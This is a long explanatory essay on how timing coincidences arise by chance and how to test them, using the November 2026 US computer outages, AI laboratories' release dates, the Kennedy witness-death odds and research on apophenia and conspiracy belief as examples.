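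Friday may matter more outside the stock market. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of regulators' warnings about drug side effects. People shared the Friday warnings 34 percent less on social media, and news outlets were 12 to 51 percent less likely to cover them. That suggests releasing bad news on a Friday could work as a tactic, but it doesn't show that anybody used it, and warnings issued on Fridays may differ from the rest, as the companies did.

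#### A president's tweets

Weekdays also complicate a study of Donald Trump. In *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) examined the first 731 days of his presidency, when the prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. They counted mentions of China, jobs and immigration, subjects Trump liked, in his tweets. Each extra ABC News headline about Russia or Mueller was associated with about 0.2 more of these mentions on the same day. Each extra mention was followed by about 0.4 fewer *New York Times* items about Russia or Mueller the next day, although this second result was statistically weaker.

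The researchers then tried every pair of the 55 words that Trump used most, and replaced the Mueller coverage with coverage of harmless subjects such as skiing, gardening and the economy. Only 2 of 7,425 combinations showed both more tweets and less coverage the next day. The share was about 40 times as high for Russia and Mueller. This is good evidence that the pattern was specific to that subject, though the researchers said they could not infer intention from it.

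The design used by Lewandowsky and colleagues doesn't exclude the possibility that Trump's tweets about jobs coincided with Mueller news because of the calendar. The US government usually publishes its monthly jobs figures on a Friday, and news from the Mueller investigation often broke on Friday afternoons. If Trump tweeted about jobs when the figures came out, he would tend to do so on days with plenty of Mueller news, even if he had no wish to distract anyone. The researchers controlled for differences between weeks, long-term trends and the tweets of the previous ten days, but their listed controls do not include the day of the week. Controlling for earlier tweets would account for some of a weekly habit, but probably not a monthly one.

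They also ran the analysis with the tweets scrambled across the whole period, and the pattern disappeared. But scrambling removes weekday habits along with any diversion, so this test can't show which of the two caused the pattern.

### Shuffling dates without losing the calendar

An analyst who suspects that weekdays matter can restrict the shuffle test so that each event moves at random only to dates with the same weekday. If seasons matter too, the event also has to stay within its season. The rest of the test is unchanged. Every shuffled year then has as many events on each weekday in each season as the real year had, so any excess in the real data must come from something else.

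Suppose Alder and Birch each make ten announcements in a year of 250 working days, five during the ten days of the trade fair and five on other days. On three mornings, both make an announcement. If the analyst shuffles the dates over the whole year, three or more shared mornings turn up in only about one shuffle in 200. If the analyst instead shuffles fair dates only among fair days and the other dates only among ordinary days, three or more turn up in over half of the shuffles, so the shared mornings no longer look like evidence of a connection.

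When nobody knows which dates are special, the analyst can shift each event at random, for example by up to a week in either direction, and recount the matches. This keeps the busy and quiet parts of the year roughly in place but breaks up exact matches. Shifting by whole weeks also preserves the weekdays. If same-day matches are much more common in the real data than in the shifted data, the events line up more tightly than the season explains. The cause could still be a one-day conference, because the shift also moves events off the conference date.

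For events that come in bursts, such as news stories during a storm, shifting one party's whole record by several weeks works better. Moving each story separately would break up the bursts, so the comparison would again be with a world in which nobody reacts to anything.

A shuffle that keeps too much of the original timing is a weak test. If an event may move only to another Tuesday in the same fortnight, it has two possible dates, and the shuffled years will look almost like the real one whether or not anyone coordinated. A careful shuffle can also hide real coordination. If Alder and Birch agreed to launch together at the fair, the result may look normal in a test that holds their fair-day announcements in place.

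### Two AI companies on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to share more release dates than chance would explain, assuming a release was equally likely on any weekday. In the 265 days up to 22 September 2026, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, and they shared two dates, Thursday 5 February and Tuesday 22 September. Both had also released models on Tuesday 5 August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models.

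None of these dates was a Monday or a Friday. Suppose that both companies release flagships only from Tuesday to Thursday, which leaves 113 possible days in the period instead of 189. Suppose further that some weeks are busier because of conferences and the end of the holidays, so that half of each company's releases fall in a quarter of the weeks. With counts this small, a direct calculation can replace the shuffling:

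| Null model for 2026 | Shared days expected | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Any weekday | 0.25 | 2 percent |
| Tuesday to Thursday only | 0.42 | 6 percent |
| Tuesday to Thursday, with busy weeks | 0.57 | 9 percent |

A shared calendar makes the overlap more than four times as likely, even without any agreement. These assumptions tend to overstate the probability of a coincidence. Anthropic sometimes launches on a Monday, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in autumn 2025, and the choice of busy weeks is a guess. The true probability of overlap for this pair is probably between 2 and 9 percent.

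Ending the count on the day of the second overlap makes the overlap look more remarkable than it would over a period chosen beforehand. Nobody named these two companies in advance, either. Five laboratories form ten pairs, and if all five released on similar schedules with the same busy weeks, the chance that at least one pair would share two dates is roughly 60 percent.

A preference for midweek releases would also help explain why the four companies that released models in early September 2026 all did so between Tuesday and Thursday.

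The release dates are as consistent with rivals who follow the same calendar and otherwise ignore each other as with rivals who move a launch by a day or two to compete for headlines. Only the companies' own records of when and why each launch date changed could show which happened.

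## How the making of a timeline creates patterns

Someone has to choose which dates to record before anyone can test whether they cluster. Those choices can make events that were spread fairly evenly over a year look strikingly clustered, even if the person making them is honest and careful.

Suppose a blogger suspects that two firms, Alder and Birch, are working together and searches the past year for evidence. The firms' product launches, price changes, hirings, dismissals, patent filings and lawsuits add up to several hundred public events. The blogger's finished timeline includes six of these events, three for each firm, all within ten days in March.

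The blogger first had to decide which events counted. A product launch obviously did, but a job advertisement was included only because it appeared two days after the launch. The blogger then described different events in ways that made them look alike. Alder shortened its free trial and Birch raised its price, but the timeline says that both firms made customers pay more. It starts with the first of the six events and ends with the last, so it omits the quiet weeks on either side. The blogger also searched March more thoroughly than any other month, because the first two matches had turned up there. The timeline leaves out Alder's biggest launch of the year, in June, when Birch did nothing.

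News archives make this worse, because reporters have already picked out the unusual events. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that "no one notices when things go right." An airline whose computers work all day gets no article, so a reader of the archive can count failures but not the times a failure could have happened and didn't. During a media storm, editors also cover events they would otherwise ignore, so part of any cluster in the archive may only reflect a change in what they found interesting.

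Statisticians call the general mistake the Texas sharpshooter error, after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. The holes are close together, but they are no evidence that he can shoot. The mistake is easy to miss in a timeline because readers see the events the compiler included and not the ones left out.

### How many coincidences would have done

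Multiplicity is the number of different coincidences that the observer would have found just as striking. If there are m of them, each with probability p of arising by chance, and they are independent, the probability that at least one arises is

1 − (1 − p)^m

because (1 − p)^m is the probability that none does. With p = 0.01 and m = 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. A blogger who would have accepted any of 200 one-in-a-hundred coincidences should expect to find one.

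A few choices are enough to reach 200 possible matches. If the blogger would have accepted a match between any of eight kinds of event at Alder and any of eight kinds at Birch, there are 64 pairings. Allowing each pair to match on the same day, in the same week or in the same month makes 192 possible matches. These overlap, since two events on the same day usually also fall in the same week, so the true chance of finding at least one match is below 87 percent. Overlap doesn't change the average number of matches, which is m × p, or about two. To keep the chance of a false discovery to 5 percent with 200 independent possibilities, the blogger would have to ignore any coincidence more likely than about 1 in 3,900.

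The answer depends heavily on m. If m is 20, the chance is only 18 percent, and if it is 1,000, a coincidence is practically certain. But m is usually unknown, because people don't write down all the patterns that would have impressed them. The blogger may have made only one comparison and honestly say so, but with different dates, the blogger would have made a different one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. Other people were also looking at the same news, and those who found no pattern had nothing to post. Usually the best an analyst can do is try a low and a high guess for m and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

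### Six days in November 2026

Between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November 2026, several large American computer systems failed. Microsoft's email and other office services were disrupted for almost 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. A fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions at several other banks too. On the last day, Apple's payment and storage services, the hotel chain Marriott's website and a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems.

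Many people concluded that somebody was attacking the country. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages weren't connected (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*).

In *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, the commentator Michael Sellers (2026) tried to work out the odds, and he took more care than most people who make this kind of argument. He counted only significant disruptions at nationally important institutions, and he counted each underlying failure once, however many services it affected. He listed eight incidents, at Microsoft, the FAA, the payroll software company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the NSA and Marriott. He then searched back to 17 August and found seven earlier incidents, with at most two in any six-day group. By the time he made this comparison,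 he had added Amazon Web Services, which brought his November count to nine.

Seven incidents in the 87 days before 12 November is an average of 0.48 every six days. If incidents followed a Poisson process at that rate, the chance of nine or more in a particular six-day window would be about 1 in 400 million. Such a cluster would still be very unlikely if the window could start at any time, as the scan statistic allows. So if Sellers's two counts are comparable, chance can't explain the week.

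The two sets of incidents probably aren't comparable. All seven of his earlier incidents involved either air traffic control or a company that provides computing and network services to other businesses, such as Google Cloud or Cloudflare. In those 87 days he found no failure at a bank, airline, hotel chain, payroll company or phone maker in its own right. Six of the nine November incidents were at such organisations or at an intelligence agency. Either these failures hardly ever happened between August and early November, or his search missed them.

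The second possibility is more likely, at least for the smaller incidents. The November incidents included a 90-minute interruption to United's departures and a problem with signing in to Marriott's website and app. Few people would remember either in an ordinary week. On 3 November, customers of the internet provider Spectrum in Bakersfield and several other states reported losing service, according to International Business Times' *Spectrum Down?* (2026). That may have been too minor for Sellers's list, but his first rule doesn't make this clear because he never defined "significant" or "nationally important".

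Other writers' counts varied. Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, agreed with Sellers's first total. Sabin named seven organisations, and Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, opened with four. Sellers mentioned reports of problems at the stockbroker Charles Schwab and the National Weather Service but left them out of his count, which they would have raised to eleven.

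Chance would be a reasonable explanation if the true average were three incidents every six days, because nine or more would then occur in at least one of a year's 61 separate six-day blocks about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, there would have been about 43 incidents in the 87 days, and Sellers would have missed 36 of them. That seems like a lot to miss. The most likely explanation is that the week was unusually bad but his uneven search made it look far worse.

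#### A record week in a quiet month

The website Downdetector, where people report service failures, gives a more consistent record because it collects reports the same way every week. Its figures seemed to support both sides. In the seven days to 16 November it received nearly 6 million reports from the United States, the highest weekly total in a year. But it had counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five, as Walker also reported.

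Both figures are right, because one counts reports and the other counts outages. Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Microsoft's failure, with 3.9 million US reports, and Apple's, with about 81,000, each count as one large outage. But Microsoft's adds about 48 times as much as Apple's to the weekly total of reports.

By Tuesday 17 November the weekly total had reached a record 6.4 million reports, four times the usual figure according to Gioino. Most were about a single Microsoft outage. Without them the total would have been about 2.5 million, compared with 1.6 million in a typical week. Some of the remaining reports were side effects of the outage. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, found that reports about Gmail rose more than 40-fold, probably because messages to Outlook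 users bounced and the senders blamed their own email service.

The monthly count was low because October had been quiet. Four large outages happened in the week itself, so there can have been hardly any in the rest of the 30 days. At five a month, the chance of four or more in a particular week is about 3 percent, so a year should contain one or two such weeks by chance. Downdetector had recorded two other such weeks in the past year, one of them at Christmas, and both had more than four outages. By Downdetector's definition, the November cluster was uncommon but needed no special explanation.

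Downdetector's figure for 17 November is harder to dismiss. It flagged problems at 67 US services, the most on any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day. Some of those problems may have been knock-on effects, as with Gmail, but nobody has shown that they all were. At the typical rate of 16 a day, an ordinary 87-day period contains about 1,400 flags. Most will be trivial or repeated, but a determined searcher would find plenty of material in any week.

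As the figures spread, their meaning changed. Walker and Sabin both wrote that the week had the most outages in a year, but the record was for the number of reports. Descriptions of single incidents also varied. ABC News wrote that a few thousand Apple users had reported problems, far fewer than Downdetector's 81,000. The NSA called its trouble a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", while Sellers wrote that the network went down. Sellers was closer to the truth, since the disruption lasted three days and the agency sent most of its headquarters staff home on the first. But a classified network has no public users to report problems, so the incident he found most remarkable could not have appeared in Downdetector's data.

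Earlier clusters had also surprised people. In *Multiple, seemingly unrelated technical problems down major websites over three-week span*, Karlis (2019) asked whether a run of failures at Facebook, Twitter and other sites was related or a coincidence. After Amazon's, Microsoft's and Cloudflare's cloud services all failed within a month, a blogger couldn't remember a similar cluster (*What's with all these cloud outages?*). People then still remembered the day in July 2015 when the New York Stock Exchange and United Airlines both stopped operating. A search limited to 90 days, or to one person's memory, misses earlier clusters, so each new one looks like the first.

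#### The causes

Counting can show only whether the week was unusual. To find out whether anyone arranged the failures, investigators had to look at the cause of each one. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected the organisations' first explanations, and several organisations later gave more detail.

| Organisation | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
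| Microsoft | 12 November | An old software defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand |
| FAA | 13 November | A new router, after which a flood of data overwhelmed older equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A "technology issue" |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| NSA | 17 November | Patches to the programming language PHP |
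| Marriott | 17 November | A technical problem with signing in |

Microsoft's failure itself resulted from a small coincidence. According to the company's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, a fix in July had introduced a defect into the servers that route traffic to its email service. The defect did no harm in normal conditions. Then planned maintenance reduced capacity, engineers moved traffic from the meeting service Teams onto the same servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three.

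The FAA's explanation became more specific over two and a half weeks. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* at first attributed the event to a technical problem, and the agency's early investigation pointed to two sites, including one in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris was installing a router. On 30 November, L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The next day, the head of the FAA told Congress that the contractor had put the new router on a flawed fibre line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). The two accounts differ on how much blame the fibre deserves, but neither involves an attacker.

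Some politicians preferred to explain the events by a common cause. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools now find security flaws very quickly, that organisations hurry to patch them before criminals can use them, and that hurried patches break things. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the rate of patching was rising.

The NSA's failure fits this explanation well. Clayton said that some of the agency's systems had not come back up properly after PHP patches, and a source confirmed this to Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). The other failures fit less well. The FAA was replacing old wiring, and a fix Microsoft made in July doesn't explain why its servers failed in November. Apple didn't say what its update was for, and Chase didn't say where its bug came from. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied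 Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) correctly notes that the explanations don't all point to the same cause.

Hurried patching also doesn't explain the dates well. It should raise failures for months, not only for six days. But October was quiet, and leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and British data have fallen since about 2022. Patching is therefore a partial common cause, which clearly explains one failure and perhaps one or two more.

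#### The claims of an attack

On 18 November, three senior officials told a House committee that they had found no sign of an attack (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Clayton said the outages were "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI, said its cyber teams had been involved from the first day and had no indication of malicious activity. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, put his confidence at 98 percent.

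Mullin was less convincing because he had suggested on television two days earlier that AI might be responsible. He and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had also given different explanations for the ground stop. The federal board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and Hanson found that no federal agency had published a review of the outages as a group. The technical accounts from Microsoft and L3Harris are better evidence against an attack, because they describe specific faults in enough detail for engineers to check. Chase's and United's explanations include almost no detail that can be checked.

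The theory that the outages were connected spread widely. The monitoring company PeakMetrics analysed social media posts about six of the outages and found that more than half of the posts about Chase linked its outage to others. Somebody invented a statement in which Chase's chief executive blamed North Korean and Russian hackers. Suspected bots circulated identical posts that linked Microsoft's outage to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to banking outages in Japan and Paraguay. On the second day of the Microsoft outage, speculative posts nearly tripled.

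Sabin reported that PeakMetrics found suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. Like Sellers's nine outages, that figure needs a comparison before it can suggest a campaign. Sabin gave one only for Workday, where suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts and 27 percent of the other posts about the outage. The bots' share was only slightly higher among the conspiratorial posts, most of which were apparently written by people. PeakMetrics saw a small number of foreign state media and allied accounts but could not say how many of the bots were tied to them.

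### Fifteen named people

The Sunday Times in London made a simpler version of the same mistake in February 1967. It reported that 15 witnesses connected with the assassination of President Kennedy had died in little more than three years, and that an actuary had put the odds against this at "100,000 trillion to one". The film *Executive Action* repeated the odds in 1973, by which time the count of dead witnesses had risen to 18.

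Later in the 1970s, the House Select Committee on Assassinations asked the newspaper where the figure had come from. The newspaper replied that it was a careless mistake, which its staff had noticed after the first edition went out. The actuary had answered correctly, but the staff had asked the wrong question. They had asked for the odds that 15 named people, out of the whole population of the United States, would die in that period. They should have asked for the odds that any 15 of the people in the index of the Warren Commission, which had investigated the assassination, would die.

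If each of 15 people named in advance has a 7.4 percent chance of dying in the period, the chance that all of them die is 0.074^15, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion. But 552 people gave evidence to the commission, and the same 7.4 percent would mean about 41 deaths among them. Even at 1 percent a year, close to the national death rate at the time, about 18 of them would have died by February 1967. The newspaper chose 15 people who had already died, then calculated the odds as if it had named them in advance.

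People who compile lists of mysterious deaths choose deaths that seem mysterious, so witnesses who died of cancer in hospital were less likely to be included. This helps explain why many of the deaths on these lists were shootings or accidents, which account for a minority of all deaths.

The committee's staff considered calculating better odds but decided they couldn't. The lists included people who had known Lee Harvey Oswald, people who had known his killer, Jack Ruby, and reporters who had covered the story. The calculation required the total number of people in each such group, which nobody knew. The staff instead looked into individual deaths and found no evidence that the assassination or its investigation had caused them.

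### Making the list before the pattern

The best protection is to write down the inclusion rule before looking for events. For outages, the rule might be to include every failure longer than an hour that a US company with at least ten million customers records on its own status page. The rule should be specific enough that two people who apply it separately get the same list. Fixed calendar weeks are better than a period that starts with the first interesting failure. If possible, someone who doesn't know which week is under suspicion should decide the borderline cases.

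Control periods need as much searching as the suspicious one, with the same sources, search terms and number of hours. This is difficult because reporters publish lists of incidents after a cluster but not after a dull week in September, which makes the cluster easier to search. Sellers could have picked such a week at random and searched it for failures at airlines, banks and hotel chains. If he had found six, his nine would have looked ordinary. Records kept for another purpose, such as Downdetector's, avoid much of this problem.

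A cluster that suggested a theory can't also be used to test it. The blogger who noticed Alder and Birch in March should write down exactly what pattern to expect and then count matches in the following year. There is then only one pattern to look for, so m is 1.

The analyst should also list the non-coincidences. Suppose that in 250 working days Alder makes an announcement on 25 and Birch on 30, and that they share four. A timeline of the four shared mornings looks like a plan. The full record looks like this:

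| | Birch announces | Birch does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alder announces | 4 | 21 |
| Alder does not | 26 | 199 |

If one firm makes announcements on 25 of the year's 250 business days and another does so on 30, and their dates are unconnected, they will share three days on average (25 × 30/250). They will share four or more in about one year in three. The 47 days on which only one firm announced something are as much a part of the evidence as the four days they shared.

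For the November outages, the equivalent list would include organisations that installed the same PHP patches as the NSA and had no trouble. PHP is so common that there must have been many. Unless an unusual number of other patched systems also failed that week, the patches explain the NSA's outage but not why the others happened around the same time.

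## Why people see a plan in unrelated events

News events falling on the same morning four times may be ordinary, but people usually see a connection before anyone has counted how often this happens. Seeing a meaningful connection among unrelated things is commonly called apophenia.

The idea came from the study of mental illness. Klaus Conrad, a German psychiatrist who was an army doctor early in the Second World War, described how schizophrenia began in soldiers, according to *Theory of the remission process of schizophrenia (Nakai)*. He called the first phase "trema" and likened it to an actor's tension before going on stage. The patient feels that something is about to happen, grows mistrustful and comes to believe that everything is directed at him. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains that this may lead to "apophany" (from Greek words for "away from" and "show"), when the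 meaning of it all comes as a revelation and the dread lifts. Conrad thought the illness might start with a fault in perception and the delusion might be an attempt to make sense of a world that had become incomprehensible, according to *A Possible Link between Anxiety and Schizophrenia*.

People now also use "apophenia" for healthy people who see connections between unrelated events, without the dread or sense of revelation in the original meaning. Someone who posts the headlines of two rival firms and says they coordinated their news that morning isn't ill. This wider use makes apophenia easy to confuse with a simpler mistake, misunderstanding what randomness looks like. When people make up a sequence of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails about 60 percent of the time, while a real coin switches half the time. Five tosses in a row come out the same 1 time in 16 with a real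 coin, but only about 1 time in 39 with 60 percent switching, so someone who expects that much switching will find real coins suspiciously streaky.

Arithmetic can correct a person who underestimates how often streaks occur by chance. In apophenia, the person also thinks the streak means something. A gambler can believe in streaks without thinking that anyone arranged them, and someone who judges coin tosses correctly can still suspect two firms of a plot. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people who make one error also tend to make the other.

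### Coin tosses and conspiracy theories

*Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) reports five online studies of Americans, which suggest that people who see patterns in random events are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. In the first study, 264 people rated strings of ten random coin tosses from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). They also rated well-known conspiracy theories and an invented one about the drink Red Bull. People who saw more order in the coin tosses tended to believe more in both. The correlations were 0.37 for the well-known theories and 0.44 for the invented one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The coin ratings therefore account for about 14 percent of the variation in belief in the well-known theories.

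In the third study, 214 people looked for patterns in paintings, either Jackson Pollock's irregular brush strokes or Victor Vasarely's orderly designs. Those who saw patterns in the Pollocks tended to believe more strongly in the well-known theories, with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation was zero for the Vasarelys, where almost everyone saw patterns, so the link probably doesn't come from some people giving high ratings to everything.

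That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but another result in the same study makes the objection plausible again. Hardly anyone recognised the paintings, yet people who claimed more familiarity with them also believed more in the well-known theories, with a correlation of 0.38. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggested that believers may overestimate their own knowledge. Some participants may also have agreed with whatever they were asked, which would inflate all these correlations.

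Correlations don't show whether seeing patterns leads people to believe conspiracy theories or the reverse, so two of the studies tried to change one and measure the other. In one, 223 people guessed the next coin toss in each string. The researchers told half of them to look for a pattern and told the rest that the strings were random. The first group saw more of a pattern (4.03 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale), but did not believe in conspiracy theories more than the second group did.

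In the other experiment, 228 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged suspicion about the September 11 attacks and surveillance by the National Security Agency. Those who read the suspicious version agreed more with statements such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence" (4.73 versus 4.36). They also believed slightly more in conspiracy theories about other subjects. So there is some evidence that suspecting one plot makes people more likely to suspect others. There is much less evidence that looking for patterns makes people suspect plots.

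An earlier paper, *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?* (Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit, 2015), tested whether people who believe in conspiracy theories start from the assumption that randomness is unlikely. Participants judged the randomness of strings of 12 symbols, such as XOOXOXOOOOXX. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy?*, their judgements broadly followed a mathematical estimate of how random each string was, but three studies found no association with conspiracy belief. In a statement, the University of Fribourg made the stronger claim that there was no link and that researchers must drop the hypothesis.

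Van Prooijen and colleagues offered two ways to reconcile the results. First, Dieguez and his co-authors had chosen their strings to vary in complexity, and some, such as 12 identical symbols, would hardly ever occur by chance. A person who is good at recognising randomness would also be good at recognising its absence, and a single score that mixes the two could hide a relationship. Second, the participants in at least two of the three studies were undergraduates, and earlier research had linked paranormal belief to errors about probability in the general population but not among students. Both explanations are reasonable, but van Prooijen and colleagues didn't test either.

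Later studies haven't settled whether people who see patterns in noise are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, found that people who reported seeing objects in images of pure noise were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, then tested 723 people in a design that separated false alarms (reporting a pattern that isn't there) from the ability to tell patterns from noise. Illusory pattern perception was clearly related to paranormal beliefs, but its relationship to conspiracy beliefs depended on how often the images really contained a pattern. For both kinds of belief, other differences mattered more than illusory pattern perception.

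A modest correlation remains in some samples and with some tasks. It is too weak to justify dismissing a particular person's suspicion as a failure to understand chance.

#### Feeling out of control

Other research looks at the situation a person is in. In 2008 the psychologists Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments on people who felt they lacked control. These people saw more images in visual noise, more false correlations in stock market information and more conspiracies. The result was appealing because it would explain why rumours of a plot spread during a crisis.

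It has not held up well. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* lists several failures to repeat findings of this kind. Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments on magical thinking, paranormal belief, conspiracy belief and the tendency to see intention behind events, and found none of the predicted effects. A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, found only a small and statistically non-significant effect on conspiracy beliefs.

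Most of the replication attempts used a different method of threatening people's sense of control or measured a different outcome, so they don't rule out the original effects under the original conditions. The main exception was a direct replication, but it concerned belief in a controlling god. Still, an effect that disappears when researchers vary the method is a poor explanation for what people do in a real crisis, where conditions differ from those in the laboratory.

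### When noticing a coincidence is sound reasoning

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, argued that seeing connections is usually sound reasoning about possible causes, not the fault that the research above takes it to be. They began with two clusters in London, where the same habit of mind led first to a discovery and later to a false belief. In 1854 cholera killed more than 500 people in a fortnight, most of them in a small part of Soho. The physician John Snow, who already doubted that bad air spread the disease, found that the victims lived near a water pump in Broad Street, and he correctly blamed the water. Ninety years later, Londoners saw clusters in where the flying bombs fell, but Clarke's count did not support them.

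Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that a coincidence is more than an unlikely event. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but so does any other exact sequence of ten tosses, and nobody is amazed by HTHHTHTTTH. Ten heads are striking because another explanation, such as a two-headed coin, would make them far more likely. The New York lottery drew the digits 9-1-1 on 11 September 2002. Any other three digits were just as improbable, but these made people wonder about a cause because they matched the date.

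"From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries" defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory a person currently favours, but not necessarily by enough to make the person accept it. Whether the support is enough depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event is under the alternative than under the current theory, and on the prior, which is how probable the alternative seemed beforehand. If a coin from a shop's till lands heads ten times in a row, that is a coincidence, because two-headed coins are so rare in tills. The same result with a conjuror's coin has the same likelihood ratio but is good evidence of a trick, because a conjuror is more likely to use a two-headed coin.

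In one experiment, people judged results from a test of either psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought, or genetic engineering. When the statistical support was equal, they tended to call the psychokinesis result a mere coincidence and the genetic result evidence. As an invented example, suppose a self-described psychic gets 70 heads in 100 coin tosses, and 70 of 100 animals born after a genetic treatment are male. If heads and males each had an even chance, a result of 70 or more would occur only about once in 25,000 attempts in either case. It is still reasonable to believe the treatment works and doubt the psychic.

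In other experiments, people judged the strength of coincidences involving shared birthdays and the positions of bombs. Their judgments corresponded well to the statistical support for a cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people mostly weigh coincidences accurately but go wrong by overestimating how plausible a new cause is.

The habit of looking for a common cause behind coincidences can lead to discoveries, as it did for Edmond Halley. Griffiths (2004) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, how Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Three observations are too few for a statistical test. But Newton's physics allowed for a comet in a closed orbit, so a single comet was a plausible common cause, and Halley predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. It reappeared that December.

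Experiments on control also give this view some support. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants often reported controlling events they had no influence over. They tended to do so when their actions happened to match the events for a while. In simulations, sensitivity to these accidental matches was enough to produce the illusion, without any inflated belief in one's own powers.

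The account may also explain some of the conflict over coin tosses. A person could judge randomness as well as anyone and still think secret agreements are common. That person would judge a string of Xs and Os as others do but read a great deal into two press releases. The National Security Agency experiment fits this explanation, because people who have just read about one secret programme have a reason, good or bad, to think others are more likely.

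Far-fetched prior beliefs don't seem to fully explain why people see a plan in unrelated events. Londoners who thought the Germans were aiming at particular districts suspected a plausible cause, since armies do aim bombs. They probably went wrong because they heard about the bad clusters but had no count of the areas that weren't hit. Someone reading a selective timeline can make the same mistake, even if their prior beliefs are sensible.

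### Mistaking a muddle for a plan

Even before they consider the timing, people may overestimate the chance of a plan when the events are other people's actions. In 1968 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. His main reason was that outsiders see what a government does but not the internal bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions that led to it. Imagining one rational plan is simpler, even for officials who know that no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

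In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

Governments can misjudge each other's plans even when they are in contact. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly thought that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the Japanese foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so.

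Jervis called these ideas hypotheses and supported them with historical cases. He didn't count how often governments avoided the error, so the cases show that it happens but not how common it is. Better evidence comes from the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as the more disciplined and united one, so at least one party was wrong.

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, applied the argument to intelligence analysts. An analyst usually has to turn scattered reports into a coherent story, and a plan makes a more coherent story than a series of blunders. Signs of a plan may also be visible at once, while proof of confusion often emerges only later, in memoirs and government archives. An analyst who assumes central direction may then treat one official's stray remark as policy, or mistake a weak government's changes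 of mind for cunning.

Heuer thought people also expect causes to resemble their effects, so a great event seems to need a great cause. Many people found it hard to accept that someone as insignificant as Lee Harvey Oswald could change history by killing President Kennedy. It is similarly hard to accept that a faulty router could stop air traffic across a country.

Both men wrote mainly about what happens inside a single government or group. A claim that separate firms coordinated assumes more, because the firms don't share a boss. People may make this extra assumption without noticing when they use a collective name such as "the media" or "Big Tech", which makes many rivals sound like one organisation.

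### Dismissing a real pattern

People also make the opposite error of treating a real pattern as a coincidence. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's terms, this can happen when they assign too low a prior probability to a cause. Jervis cites Henry Kissinger's view that European statesmen were slow to recognise the threat from Napoleon because they were used to opponents who wanted to adjust the existing order, not overthrow it.

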